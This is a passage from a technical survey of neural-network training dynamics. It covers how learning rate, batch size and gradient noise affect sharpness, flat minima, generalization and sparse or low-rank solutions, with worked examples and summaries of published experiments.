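sharpness gap = ηβσ²/(4αB)

With the values used earlier (α = 0.3, β = 60 and η = 0.02), the gap is σ²/B. If σ² is 200, the sharpness settles about 4 below the threshold of 100 with batches of 50, and about 2 below it with batches of 100.

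Liao and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. In a tanh network, the sharpness settled at about 208 with full batches and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 and 131. The gap in the tanh network shrank with batch size B roughly as B^(−1.27), while the prediction was B^(−1). They tested how the gap varies with batch size rather than the gap's magnitude, which is sensitive to how α is measured.

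The formula is hard to reconcile with Andreyev and Beneventano's results. It depends only on the variance of the gradient noise, so Gaussian noise of equal variance should lower the sharpness as much as mini-batch noise does, but in their experiments it did not. They also found no consistent power law relating the gap to batch size. The formula may describe part of the effect, but it leaves out the variation in curvature between batches.

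### Noisy labels and slow drift

Mini-batch noise can disappear at the end of training. If a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient is zero on each example and therefore on every batch. Randomly changing the labels at each step maintains the noise, which makes it easier to study how persistent noise moves the network among solutions that fit the clean data.

The two-weight loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)² shows the effect. At each step, replace the target 1 with 1 + s or 1 − s at random, and let e be the output minus this noisy target. One step of SGD changes the difference between the squared weights exactly as follows:

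w₁² − w₂² → (1 − η²e²)(w₁² − w₂²)

Gradient flow leaves this difference unchanged. Gradient descent with clean labels reduces it slightly until e reaches zero. With noisy labels, e² averages at least s², so the difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 towards (1, 1), the flattest solution.

This drift is much slower than fitting the data. For example, a run might start near (4, ¼), where the sharpness is about 16, with η = 0.01 and s = 0.5. With clean labels, a small error would shrink a thousandfold in about 40 steps, but the noise takes roughly 26,000 steps to halve the sharpness. At a learning rate ten times smaller, halving it would take about 100 times as many steps, or ten times as much flow time.

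Guy Blanc and colleagues analysed this drift for neural networks in 2019. When the squared loss is near zero, the drift moves training towards solutions where the outputs on the training examples are less sensitive to the parameters, which lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In 2021, Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee proved that SGD with label noise behaves as though the loss included a penalty on curvature. The penalty's strength is proportional to η/B when steps are small, and larger learning rates make it weigh the steepest directions more heavily. In some networks, persistent noise can also drive individual parameters to zero.

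### Keeping finite steps and noise together

*Stochastic learning flow* replaces the SDE with equations for the mean m and covariance C of the parameters over many SGD runs. The mean approximately follows

dm/dτ = −∇[L + ½Tr(CH)]

where the gradient treats C as fixed. The second term is large where the parameters vary along steep directions, so it pushes the mean towards lower curvature. In the label-noise example, this term produces the slow drift.

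For one parameter with a quadratic loss, the variance obeys

dC/dτ = −2λC + η(λ² + v)C + ησ²/B

apart from an acceleration term that vanishes once the variance settles. The first term is the pull of the loss, the second comes from finite steps and varying curvature, and the third is gradient noise. With λ = 1, v = 0 and σ²/B = 1, the variance settles at exactly η/(2 − η). The pull of the loss outweighs the second term only if η is below 2λ/(λ² + v), the mini-batch stability limit derived above. An SDE with fixed noise has no second term. Making the noise depend on the parameters restores the part with v, but not ηλ²C, which causes the instability at 2/η.

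With full batches, the equations also reproduce the central flow. The equations for C and the sharpness then imply the sharpness limit of 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues had to take from observation.

Schmid and Murray tested the new equations on a two-layer linear network with eight parameters, comparing the predictions with 800 SGD runs from the same starting point. At small learning rates or large batch sizes, gradient flow predicted the average loss about as well as the new equations did. At large learning rates and small batch sizes, the new equations were much more accurate. They also correctly predicted when the runs would spread apart, which happened each time the network began to learn a new component of the target. But they overestimated how far the runs spread, and the error grew as batches got smaller.

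The equations assume that the parameters are roughly Gaussian across runs, which is less accurate with small batches. In a nonlinear network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value over 200 steps at low and moderate noise. Because C has an entry for every pair of parameters, the tests covered networks with at most a few thousand parameters.

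## Flat minima and whether they explain better test results

The best-known explanation for why large learning rates can improve test performance is that they lead to flat minima. A minimum is a point where no small movement of the parameters lowers the training loss, and it is flat if its sharpness is low. The argument has three steps:

1. Gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle at a sharp minimum.
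2. It therefore ends at a flatter minimum than a small learning rate would reach.
3. Flatter minima give better results on new data.

The first claim is well established and the second is often true, but the third fails in several settings.

### Which minima a learning rate rules out

The two-weight loss from earlier, ½(uv − 1)², has its minima where uv = 1. The sharpness at each minimum is u² + v² because the Hessian there is the outer product of the vector (v, u) with itself.

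| Minimum | Sharpness | Stable at learning rates up to |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (4, 0.25) | 16.06 | 0.125 |

Gradient descent can settle at any of these points when η = 0.1, but only at (1, 1) when η = 0.5. For SGD, variation between batches makes the limit stricter.

The threshold is only an upper limit on sharpness. At η = 0.2, both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are stable, so stability alone would not cause training to move from the second to the first.

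### When larger rates reach flatter minima

Whether a larger learning rate leads to a flatter minimum depends on how sharp the loss becomes along the path that training follows with very small steps. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates. In each comparison, all runs started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss. Let s be the highest sharpness along the path of gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, before it reaches that loss. The final sharpness barely depended on the learning rate up to a rate of about 2/s, then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the rate.

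If s is 200, for example, the change comes at a learning rate of 0.01. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.01 makes almost no difference to the final sharpness, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly halves it. Matveev and colleagues mainly used networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 images, but found the same pattern in convolutional networks, a residual network and a vision Transformer.

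Mini-batch noise might also move training towards flat minima. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) tests this on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network with SGD, saved copies at several times, and trained each copy with full-batch gradient descent to reach the bottom of the loss valley it was in. During the early part of training, copies saved later reached flatter valleys and had better test results. This shows that SGD moved between valleys, but the extra SGD training could have improved the test results in ways unrelated to flatness.

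Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD has no general preference for flat minima. They study deep linear networks trained on noisy labels, which no solution fits exactly, so the batch gradients stay above zero even at a minimum. At small learning rates, SGD approximately minimizes

L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

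Among solutions with the same training loss, it therefore favours the one whose batch gradients are smallest, which may not be the flattest.

A two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs shows how label noise can affect sharpness. Suppose each output should copy one input, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. If uⱼ and vⱼ are the first-layer and last-layer weights on path j, then uⱼvⱼ = 1. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which here is 2(u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂²). If both labels are equally noisy, all four weights end at 1 and the sum is 8, the lowest possible. If the second label's noise has ten times the standard deviation of the first's, the batch gradients are smallest when v₁² is 7.1 and v₂² is 0.71, and the sum is 18.7. The second label's noisy error reaches the first layer through v₂ and the last layer through both u₁ and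 u₂. Keeping v₂ and u₁ small reduces the gradients, but a small u₁ requires a large v₁ because their product must be 1.

In this model, SGD reaches the flattest solution only when the noise is equal across outputs. Earlier proofs that label noise leads to flat minima covered networks with a single output, where noise cannot differ between outputs. Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including a Transformer. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, sharpness stopped rising.

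This is good evidence against a universal preference for flatness, but it doesn't affect the stability limit. The derivation keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate and assumes that training is fairly stable. Xu and colleagues don't settle what happens at larger rates, but they suggest that very large ones might suppress the move towards sharp solutions.

### The same function can be flat or sharp

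In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main theoretical objection to the link between flatness and test performance. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged but can make its sharpness arbitrarily high. Moving from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) in the example above raises the sharpness eightfold without changing any prediction.

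In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) accept that an artificially rescaled network can generalize well at a sharp minimum. But they note that ordinary training may never reach such networks, so sharpness could still predict test performance in practice.

Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit, but it cannot lower the sharpness below 2 for a network with uv = 1. In general, the sharpness is at least 2|uv|, so a flat minimum must have a small |uv|. Low sharpness can therefore restrict the function a network computes, even though we can infer little from high sharpness.

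### From stability to smooth functions

A two-layer ReLU network with a single input computes a function made of straight segments, with a kink for each neuron. Take a neuron with weights w and v that adds vw(x − t) to the output when x is greater than t, and nothing otherwise. It changes the slope by vw at the kink t. If we hold t fixed and the network fits its training data exactly, the sharpness is at least

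(v² + w²)m ≥ 2|vw|m

Here m is the average of (x − t)² over all training inputs, with the term set to zero for inputs to the left of t. Stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η, so |vw| can be at most 1/(ηm). A larger learning rate therefore forces the kink to be gentler.

The restriction is weak near the edge of the data. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a kink at 0.5 can change the slope by at most 24/η, but a kink at 0.9 can change it by up to 3,000/η. Few inputs lie beyond 0.9, and they are close to the kink, so the neuron contributes little to the average curvature. The restriction is similarly weak near 0 for neurons that are active to the left of their kinks.

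Rotem Mulayoff and colleagues analysed stable minima in this way in 2021 for networks that fit their data perfectly. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extended the analysis to noisy labels that the network does not fit exactly. They add up the size of every slope change, giving more weight to some positions than others, and prove that at a stable minimum this total is at most

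1/η − ½ + (a term that grows with the label noise and the prediction error)

Without the last term, the limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 1.5 at η = 0.5. Suppose the true function is zero, but noise makes the labels alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 at 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1. Joining these points requires slope changes that add up to about 3,900 before weighting, so at a large learning rate, a stable network can't memorize the noise. Qiao and colleagues use this to show that the network can learn at a near-optimal rate as the number of examples grows, without explicit regularization.

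This result is the strongest theoretical support for the flatness argument, because it connects the learning rate to test error through the function the network learns. It covers networks with one hidden layer, one input and squared loss, and it does not show that gradient descent will reach a good fit.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the connection between larger learning rates and smoother functions to networks with several inputs. But the protection against overfitting weakens as inputs are added. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "neural shattering", in which each neuron responds to only a few training examples. Such a neuron can have large weights while adding little to the average curvature,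 like the kink at 0.9. High-dimensional data make shattering easier because more of the data lie near the edge. If points fill a ball evenly, the outer tenth of its radius contains 10% of them in one dimension, 47% in six and more than 99.99% in 100.

Liang and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons on 512 examples at a learning rate of 0.5. As the number of inputs rose from one to six, the training loss fell while the error against the true function rose. In a separate test with five inputs and equal flow time, larger learning rates caused more shattering.

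### Flat minima that overfit

The protection against fitting noise can also disappear with logistic loss, whose curvature approaches zero as a classifier grows more confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct a network that gives the labelled class of every one of n training examples a score of size γ, even if the labels are random. The sharpness is at most of the order of

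(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The factor n²γ reflects the large weights that the network needs to switch between labels, but the exponential outweighs it as γ grows. With 100 examples, raising γ from 10 to 20 reduces this expression about 11,000-fold. The loss around the network's weights is then extremely flat, yet the network is confidently wrong wherever the labels are wrong.

Dinh and colleagues had shown only that sharp minima can generalize. Qiao and Wang show that flat minima can fail to generalize, but they don't show that gradient descent finds the ones that fail. In their simulations, large learning rates still produced simpler and smoother functions than small ones. They also prove that under logistic loss, flatness gives near-optimal accuracy in regions where the classifier remains uncertain, if the classifier already generalizes to some extent.

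*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a convex problem in which some flat minima generalize well and others generalize poorly. On this problem, a form of gradient descent designed to find flat minima can converge to one that generalizes poorly. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a general guarantee but gives little information about how often the problem occurs.

### Comparing trained image classifiers

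Kaur and colleagues tested the link between flatness and test results directly. They trained the image classifier VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, in batches of 100 or 5,000 images, until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which penalizes increases in the loss near the current parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales activations using batch averages.

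| Change in training | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | lower | higher |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | lower | levels off |
| Larger learning rate and batch size, same ratio | lower | about the same |
| Stronger SAM penalty, batches of 100 | lower | higher |
| Stronger SAM penalty, batches of 5,000 | lower | no better, sometimes worse |
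| Batch normalization at large learning rates | similar | higher |

The flatness argument seems to fit the small-batch results but not the comparison between batch sizes, because small-batch runs were much more accurate than large-batch runs that had the same sharpness. When Kaur and colleagues kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size fixed, accuracy stayed about the same while sharpness changed. This suggests that the benefit of large rates in these networks came mainly from gradient noise. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because large rates improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000 when the network used batch normalization.

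These experiments mostly used one architecture, and they matched training accuracy but not training loss. They also leave open whether another measure of flatness would do better. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used measures designed to stay the same when layers are rescaled, including the Fisher–Rao norm. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten random starting points under several forms of regularization:

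| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.571 |

The most accurate networks here were about 170 times as sharp as the baseline. This contrast may partly reflect how closely each network fitted its training data. Judging by the reported gaps, the baseline networks classified every training image correctly, while those trained with augmentation and SAM classified about 98% correctly. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on the gradient of the loss, which approaches zero as a classifier becomes confident in correct answers. The comparison between the baseline and SAM alone is less affected by this difference in fit because both reached 100% training accuracy, although their training losses may still have differed.

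Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, every network classified all test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper. A task that requires a tight boundary may therefore need a sharp solution. These experiments mainly varied the regularization and the data, so they test the link between flatness and generalization more than the effect of the learning rate.

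The relationship between flatness and test accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of handwritten-digit and photograph datasets, then measured how far they could move the parameters in random directions before the loss on a small subset exceeded 0.1. A larger distance means a flatter minimum. Networks trained only on the small subset were flatter by this measure but had much worse test accuracy than networks trained on more data. When the researchers varied only the batch size, flatter minima did have better test accuracy. Flatness may therefore be useful for comparing similar training runs without explaining the differences between dissimilar ones.

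This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reports that larger batches led to higher sharpness in an unregularized DenseNet, but that regularized networks tended to be sharper and generalize better. In a large 2020 comparison, Yiding Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness-based measures were among the best predictors of generalization.

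### When falling sharpness means failed training

A very large learning rate can reduce the measured sharpness simply by preventing the network from learning well. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define a sharpness measure that divides the curvature of the loss by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the network's predictions. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data:

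| Learning rate | Measured sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

When the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1, sharpness fell by about three quarters and accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to unstable training that never converged properly. That is plausible, but it means the table does not compare fully trained networks with the same training loss. The results also come from a single random starting point. They still show that low sharpness is a poor guide to test accuracy unless the networks fit their training data equally well.

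Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their measure explains why flat minima generalize, but their evidence for this is weak. The exact measure does not change when layers are rescaled, but the approximation they used in their experiments does. In their batch-size comparisons, its value was always between about 430 and 500 times the ordinary sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it added little information beyond that sum. They also derive an upper bound on the generalization gap, but as printed it has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

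### Flatness can conflict with small weights

Raising the learning rate can lower sharpness but also make the weights larger, which loses some of the benefit of small weights. Gradient flow from a small starting point tends to keep the weights small. In the experiments by Matveev and colleagues, the networks' final weights got larger as the learning rate rose above 2/s. In some settings, the test error was lowest at an intermediate rate.

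They prove that such a compromise can be best in a simple model that multiplies each input by a squared weight and adds the results. Take a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. If the squared weights are a and b, every solution satisfies a + 2b = 2. The squared length of the weight vector is a + b, and the sharpness is 4(a + 4b). Suppose that the correct values are a = b = ⅔, and that new inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1:

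| Solution (a, b) | Squared length | Sharpness | Stable at rates up to | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), smallest weights | 1 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| (⅔, ⅔), correct | 1.33 | 13.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (2, 0), flattest | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.22 |

The solution with the smallest weights relies on the larger input, because a smaller weight on that input is enough to reach the target. But the output is also more sensitive to that weight, which raises the sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.2, neither the correct solution nor the one with the smallest weights is stable. If the true values were (2, 0) instead, the same preference for flatness would help, so its usefulness depends on the task.

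### Flatter solutions that fail on long sequences

Kamber and Parhi provide the clearest example of larger learning rates leading to flatter but worse solutions. Their linear recurrent network stores what it has read in a hidden state h, a vector of 128 numbers that it updates after reading each item y:

hₖ₊₁ = W₁hₖ + W₂yₖ

It then predicts the next item as W₃hₖ₊₁. An item read i steps before the latest one therefore has weight W₃W₁ⁱW₂ in the prediction. Beyond the training length, these weights depend on the eigenvalues of W₁. An eigenvalue of 0.99 makes an item's influence fade, while one of 1.01 multiplies it by about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

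Kamber and Parhi trained the network with full-batch gradient descent on 16,384 sequences, in separate experiments with 4, 8 or 16 prediction steps per sequence. They measured sharpness at every training step. All runs that ended at the edge of stability had a sharpness close to 2/η, so larger rates gave flatter minima. Those larger rates also gave W₁ a larger spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue, counting only eigenvalues that affect predictions). When prediction errors grew on long sequences, they grew faster in the runs with larger rates.

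This is strong evidence against a general link between flatness and test performance, because the runs were matched on training loss and had no mini-batch noise. Sharpness was measured on short sequences, so it may not reflect errors that appear only on longer ones.

It is less clear why the flatter solutions had larger eigenvalues. Kamber and Parhi derive an exact formula for the sharpness at any minimum with the lowest possible loss. They also show that multiplying W₂ by a number and dividing W₃ by the same number can make such a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction, which is Dinh's objection. The spectral radius therefore cannot determine the sharpness, but it could affect the lowest sharpness available. They conjecture, without proof, that this lowest value never rises as the spectral radius grows and falls over at least part of the range. If so, some large learning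 rates would rule out solutions with small eigenvalues while still allowing those with large ones.

Kamber and Parhi note that Cem Anil and colleagues reported the opposite for Transformers in 2022, with larger learning rates improving performance on longer sequences. This may be because a standard Transformer does not update its memory by multiplying it by the same matrix at every step, so it has no equivalent of an eigenvalue of 1.01 compounding over thousands of items.

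## Sparse and low-rank solutions

Flatness describes the loss around a solution. Some researchers also claim that large learning rates change the solution itself, producing networks that use fewer of their weights, neurons or internal directions. Such a network may be less able to memorize noise in its training data.

### What sparsity and rank measure

A network has sparse weights if most of its weights are zero, and sparse activations if only a few neurons respond to any given input. A network can have one without the other, because a ReLU neuron with large weights still outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative.

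The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Low rank is different from sparsity. A 2×2 matrix of ones has rank one, because its rows are the same, but contains no zeros, while the 2×2 identity matrix is half zeros and has rank two. Exact rank can be misleading in practice, since a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.001 has rank two but acts almost entirely in one direction. So researchers often count only the singular values above a cut-off, or calculate an effective rank, a smoothed count in which tiny singular values hardly matter.

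Studies of sparse and low-rank solutions measure different kinds of simplicity, and evidence for one kind does not establish the others. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) measures activations and the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) looks for neurons that have vanished or become duplicates. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studies how well training recovers a linear rule with few non-zero coefficients.

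### How a plateau in the loss can produce sparsity

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or data augmentation. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and when they lowered it. At large rates the training loss soon stopped falling, but training longer on this plateau before lowering the rate led to lower test error. This experiment used weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, so the learning rate may not account for the whole gap. Their main sparsity experiments used no explicit regularization.

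A one-parameter model shows how a plateau can arise. With the loss ¼(1 − θ²)², the curvature at θ = 1 is 2, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate η is below 1. At η = 1.1, θ ends up alternating between 0.81, where the loss is 0.028, and 1.12, where the loss is 0.015. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that SGD bounces in a similar way in this model when it draws random inputs from a narrow enough range.

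The plateau matters because of the noise it sustains. An SGD step on one random example is identical to a full-batch step with randomly altered labels. The alterations average to zero, and their variance is proportional to the training loss, so the noise disappears as the network approaches a perfect fit. If the loss instead stays near some level δ, the noise keeps roughly constant strength. Andriushchenko and colleagues model this phase with the equation

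dθ = −∇L(θ) dτ + √(ηδ) Φ(θ)ᵀ dB

Φ is the Jacobian, with one row per training example, and B is a separate Brownian motion for each example. The noise in each parameter is therefore proportional to how strongly that parameter affects the outputs.

In a diagonal linear network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. The derivative of the output with respect to uⱼ is vⱼxⱼ, so the noise in uⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, and vice versa. This noise tends to shrink a pair of weights towards zero, even though it pushes each weight up as often as down.

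For example, suppose a number is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The mean rises by 5% per step because the average factor is 1.05. But one rise and one fall together multiply the number by 0.9, so the typical value falls by about 5% per step. After 100 steps, the mean is about 130 times the starting value, while the median is about 0.5% of it. Only about 14% of runs end above their starting value, and a few runs with enormous final values account for the high mean.

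The learning rate η determines whether the typical value shrinks. Suppose the factors are 1 + 0.05η ± 0.45η, where 0.05η comes from the average gradient and ±0.45η from noise. At η = 1 the factors are 1.5 and 0.6, and the typical value shrinks by about 5% per step. At η = 0.1 they are 1.05 and 0.96, and the typical value grows by 4% over ten steps, which cover the same flow time as one step at η = 1. Per step, the growth from the average gradient is proportional to η and the shrinkage from noise to η², so reducing the learning rate weakens the shrinkage more.

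The gradient restores coefficients that the network needs to fit the data, so they persist. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and co-workers that, for a similar equation, unneeded coefficients shrink exponentially while needed ones keep fluctuating within a distance of order √(ηδ) of their correct values. Lowering the learning rate then lets the needed ones settle.

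For other networks, the sparsifying effect is a conjecture. In a ReLU network, the derivatives of the output with respect to a neuron's incoming weights are zero on every input that leaves the neuron inactive. If noise shrinks the columns of the Jacobian, each neuron should therefore become active on fewer examples. The activations would then be sparse even if none of the weights were zero.

The equation is also an approximation, and SDE models of SGD can fail at large learning rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues simulated it in small networks, with steps a tenth the size of SGD's. Jacobian rank and the number of active neurons fell much as they did under SGD, but did not fall without the noise. The researchers had tuned the noise level separately for each network, so the match is only qualitative. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette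 and colleagues (2026) prove that a related equation tracks quantities such as SGD's loss and curvature at fixed learning rates, with an error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Their proof assumes Gaussian data and a fresh example at every step.

### Tests of the plateau explanation

Andriushchenko and colleagues first trained a diagonal linear network with 200 coefficients on 80 examples, using a target with 20 non-zero coefficients. They compared a small learning rate with a large one that they lowered after 10%, 30% or 50% of training. The loss plateaued while the rate was large, and the longer this plateau lasted, the sparser the final coefficients and the lower the test loss. The loss also plateaued under full-batch gradient descent at a large rate, but the solution was much less sparse and the test loss did not improve.

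In a second test, a network with three layers of weights and 10 neurons per hidden layer learned from 50 examples produced by a similar network with only two neurons per hidden layer. All the runs reached a training loss of about 0.001, but those with longer plateaus had fewer distinct active neurons, a lower Jacobian rank and a lower test loss. Because the training losses were about equal, this is good evidence that the plateau changed which solution training reached.

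For larger networks, they calculated the average share of a layer's neurons that were active, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. In the last block of a DenseNet, an image classifier with 100 layers, this share was typically 50–60% at small learning rates and 10–20% at large ones. Test error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, was 60% at small learning rates and 35% at large ones. The Jacobian was too large to measure its rank. They leave open whether the sparser activations caused the lower test error.

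The small-rate runs may be an unusually weak baseline. In ResNet-18, the filters in the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random starting values at small rates, so those networks were probably near the lazy regime. Comparing against them partly measures the difference between learning features and hardly learning any. Small steps can also produce sparse features when the initial weights are smaller. In one two-layer network, large-rate SGD gathered the neurons around a few useful directions, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that gradient flow from small initial weights does the same, though it takes much more computation.

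A plateau at too high a learning rate can leave a network unable to fit its data. When the rate was raised further for a network learning 12 points on a line, the network could no longer fit all the points, even after the rate was lowered again.

### Stochastic collapse

Chen and colleagues explain how noise can remove whole neurons. They start from invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters, whatever the learning rate or choice of batches.

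One such set contains the networks in which a particular neuron has no bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, the neuron outputs nothing, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its incoming weights get none either, because changing them would not affect the network's output. Another set contains the networks in which two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Both get the same gradient at every step, so they stay identical. A layer with 100 neurons has 100 sets of the first kind and 4,950 of the second.

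Training that starts outside an invariant set may still move towards it. In one dimension, put the set at θ = 0, let λ be the curvature of the loss there, and suppose the single-example gradient noise has standard deviation s|θ|. With batch size B, the SDE is attracted to zero if

λ + ηs²/(2B) > 0

The second term is the shrinkage from multiplicative noise. When λ is negative, zero is a local maximum of the loss and the full gradient pushes the parameter away from it, but the noise can still be strong enough to shrink the parameter. In the example with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, λ is −0.05, s is 0.45, and η and B are both 1. The two terms sum to 0.051, close to the typical fall of 5% per step. At η = 0.1 the sum is −0.04, so the parameter moves away from zero.

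In many dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for attraction. Their theory also relies on the SDE, and they leave extending it to actual SGD steps for future work.

Tests for collapse, in which neurons vanish or become identical, used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with ReLU replaced by GELU, a smoother activation function. A neuron counted as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons counted as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of their size. Several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps.

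The batch-size results fit the simple condition less well. The condition contains η/B, so smaller batches should cause more collapse, but changing the batch size affected the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. This weakens the case that the condition explains the learning-rate trend in these networks.

### Why a longer plateau might help

Collapse could explain why staying at a large rate helps after the loss has levelled off. Chen and colleagues add noise to the equation for deep linear networks described earlier, in which training learns a target's components one after another, starting with the strongest. If ζ is the strength of the noise, a component of strength s collapses towards zero when

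s < ηζ²/2

Suppose ηζ² is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. A component of strength 0.1 then typically shrinks, while it is small, by a factor of about 22,000 over a plateau of 50 units of flow time. If the learning rate falls tenfold, the cut-off drops to 0.02 and the component can grow again. It needs about 63 units to regain its original size, or twice that after a plateau of 100 units, so training may finish before the component matters.

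This helps when weak components mostly reflect noise in the training data, as they did in Chen and colleagues' simulations, but it would hurt if those components were a real part of the target. The derivation also assumes uncorrelated inputs, initial weights aligned with the target's components, and noise with a matching structure.

In the two image classifiers, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues then reduced the rate to 0.01 at various times. When they reduced it later, the networks had fewer independent neurons at that point and reached higher final accuracy. The two trends appeared together in averages over eight runs. This supports the explanation but does not establish that the loss of independent neurons caused the gain in accuracy.

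### When large steps favour dense solutions

Full-batch instability can have the opposite effect. Suppose a diagonal linear network receives ten inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 equally often. In every training example, six of the last nine inputs equal the first and three have the opposite sign, in patterns that vary so that the nine are uncorrelated. These nine inputs always add up to three times the first, so a coefficient of 3 on the first input gives the same predictions as a coefficient of 1 on each of the other nine.

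If uⱼ and vⱼ have equal size, the stability limits are:

| Solution | Largest stable rate, full batch | Largest stable rate, batches of one |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nine coefficients of 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The curvature on a single example is twice the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 6 for the sparse solution and 18 for the dense one. Averaging over the dataset spreads the dense solution's curvature equally over nine directions, so its full-batch sharpness is only 2. Single-example SGD with a learning rate of 0.2 can settle only at the sparse solution, while full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 can settle only at the dense one.

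*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) likewise concludes that stability at large rates steers SGD towards diagonal networks that generalize, but that the constraint on full-batch gradient descent is too weak to do so. Inputs that do not average to zero are an exception. If every input has mean m, the full-batch sharpness is at least 2m² times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so a large step limits that sum even without noise. Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues show in *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* that a large step on such data can lead training to a sparse solution even when gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime.

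Stability limits only rule solutions out. Even and colleagues work out which of the remaining solutions training reaches, if it converges. Let zⱼ be the learning rate times the derivative of the loss with respect to βⱼ. The difference between the squared weights follows the same rule as in the earlier two-weight example with noisy labels:

uⱼ² − vⱼ² → (1 − zⱼ²)(uⱼ² − vⱼ²)

The smaller this difference is at the start, the closer gradient flow gets to the solution with the smallest sum of |βⱼ|, which is often the sparsest. Larger steps shrink the difference, so they act like a smaller initialization and should bring training closer to that solution.

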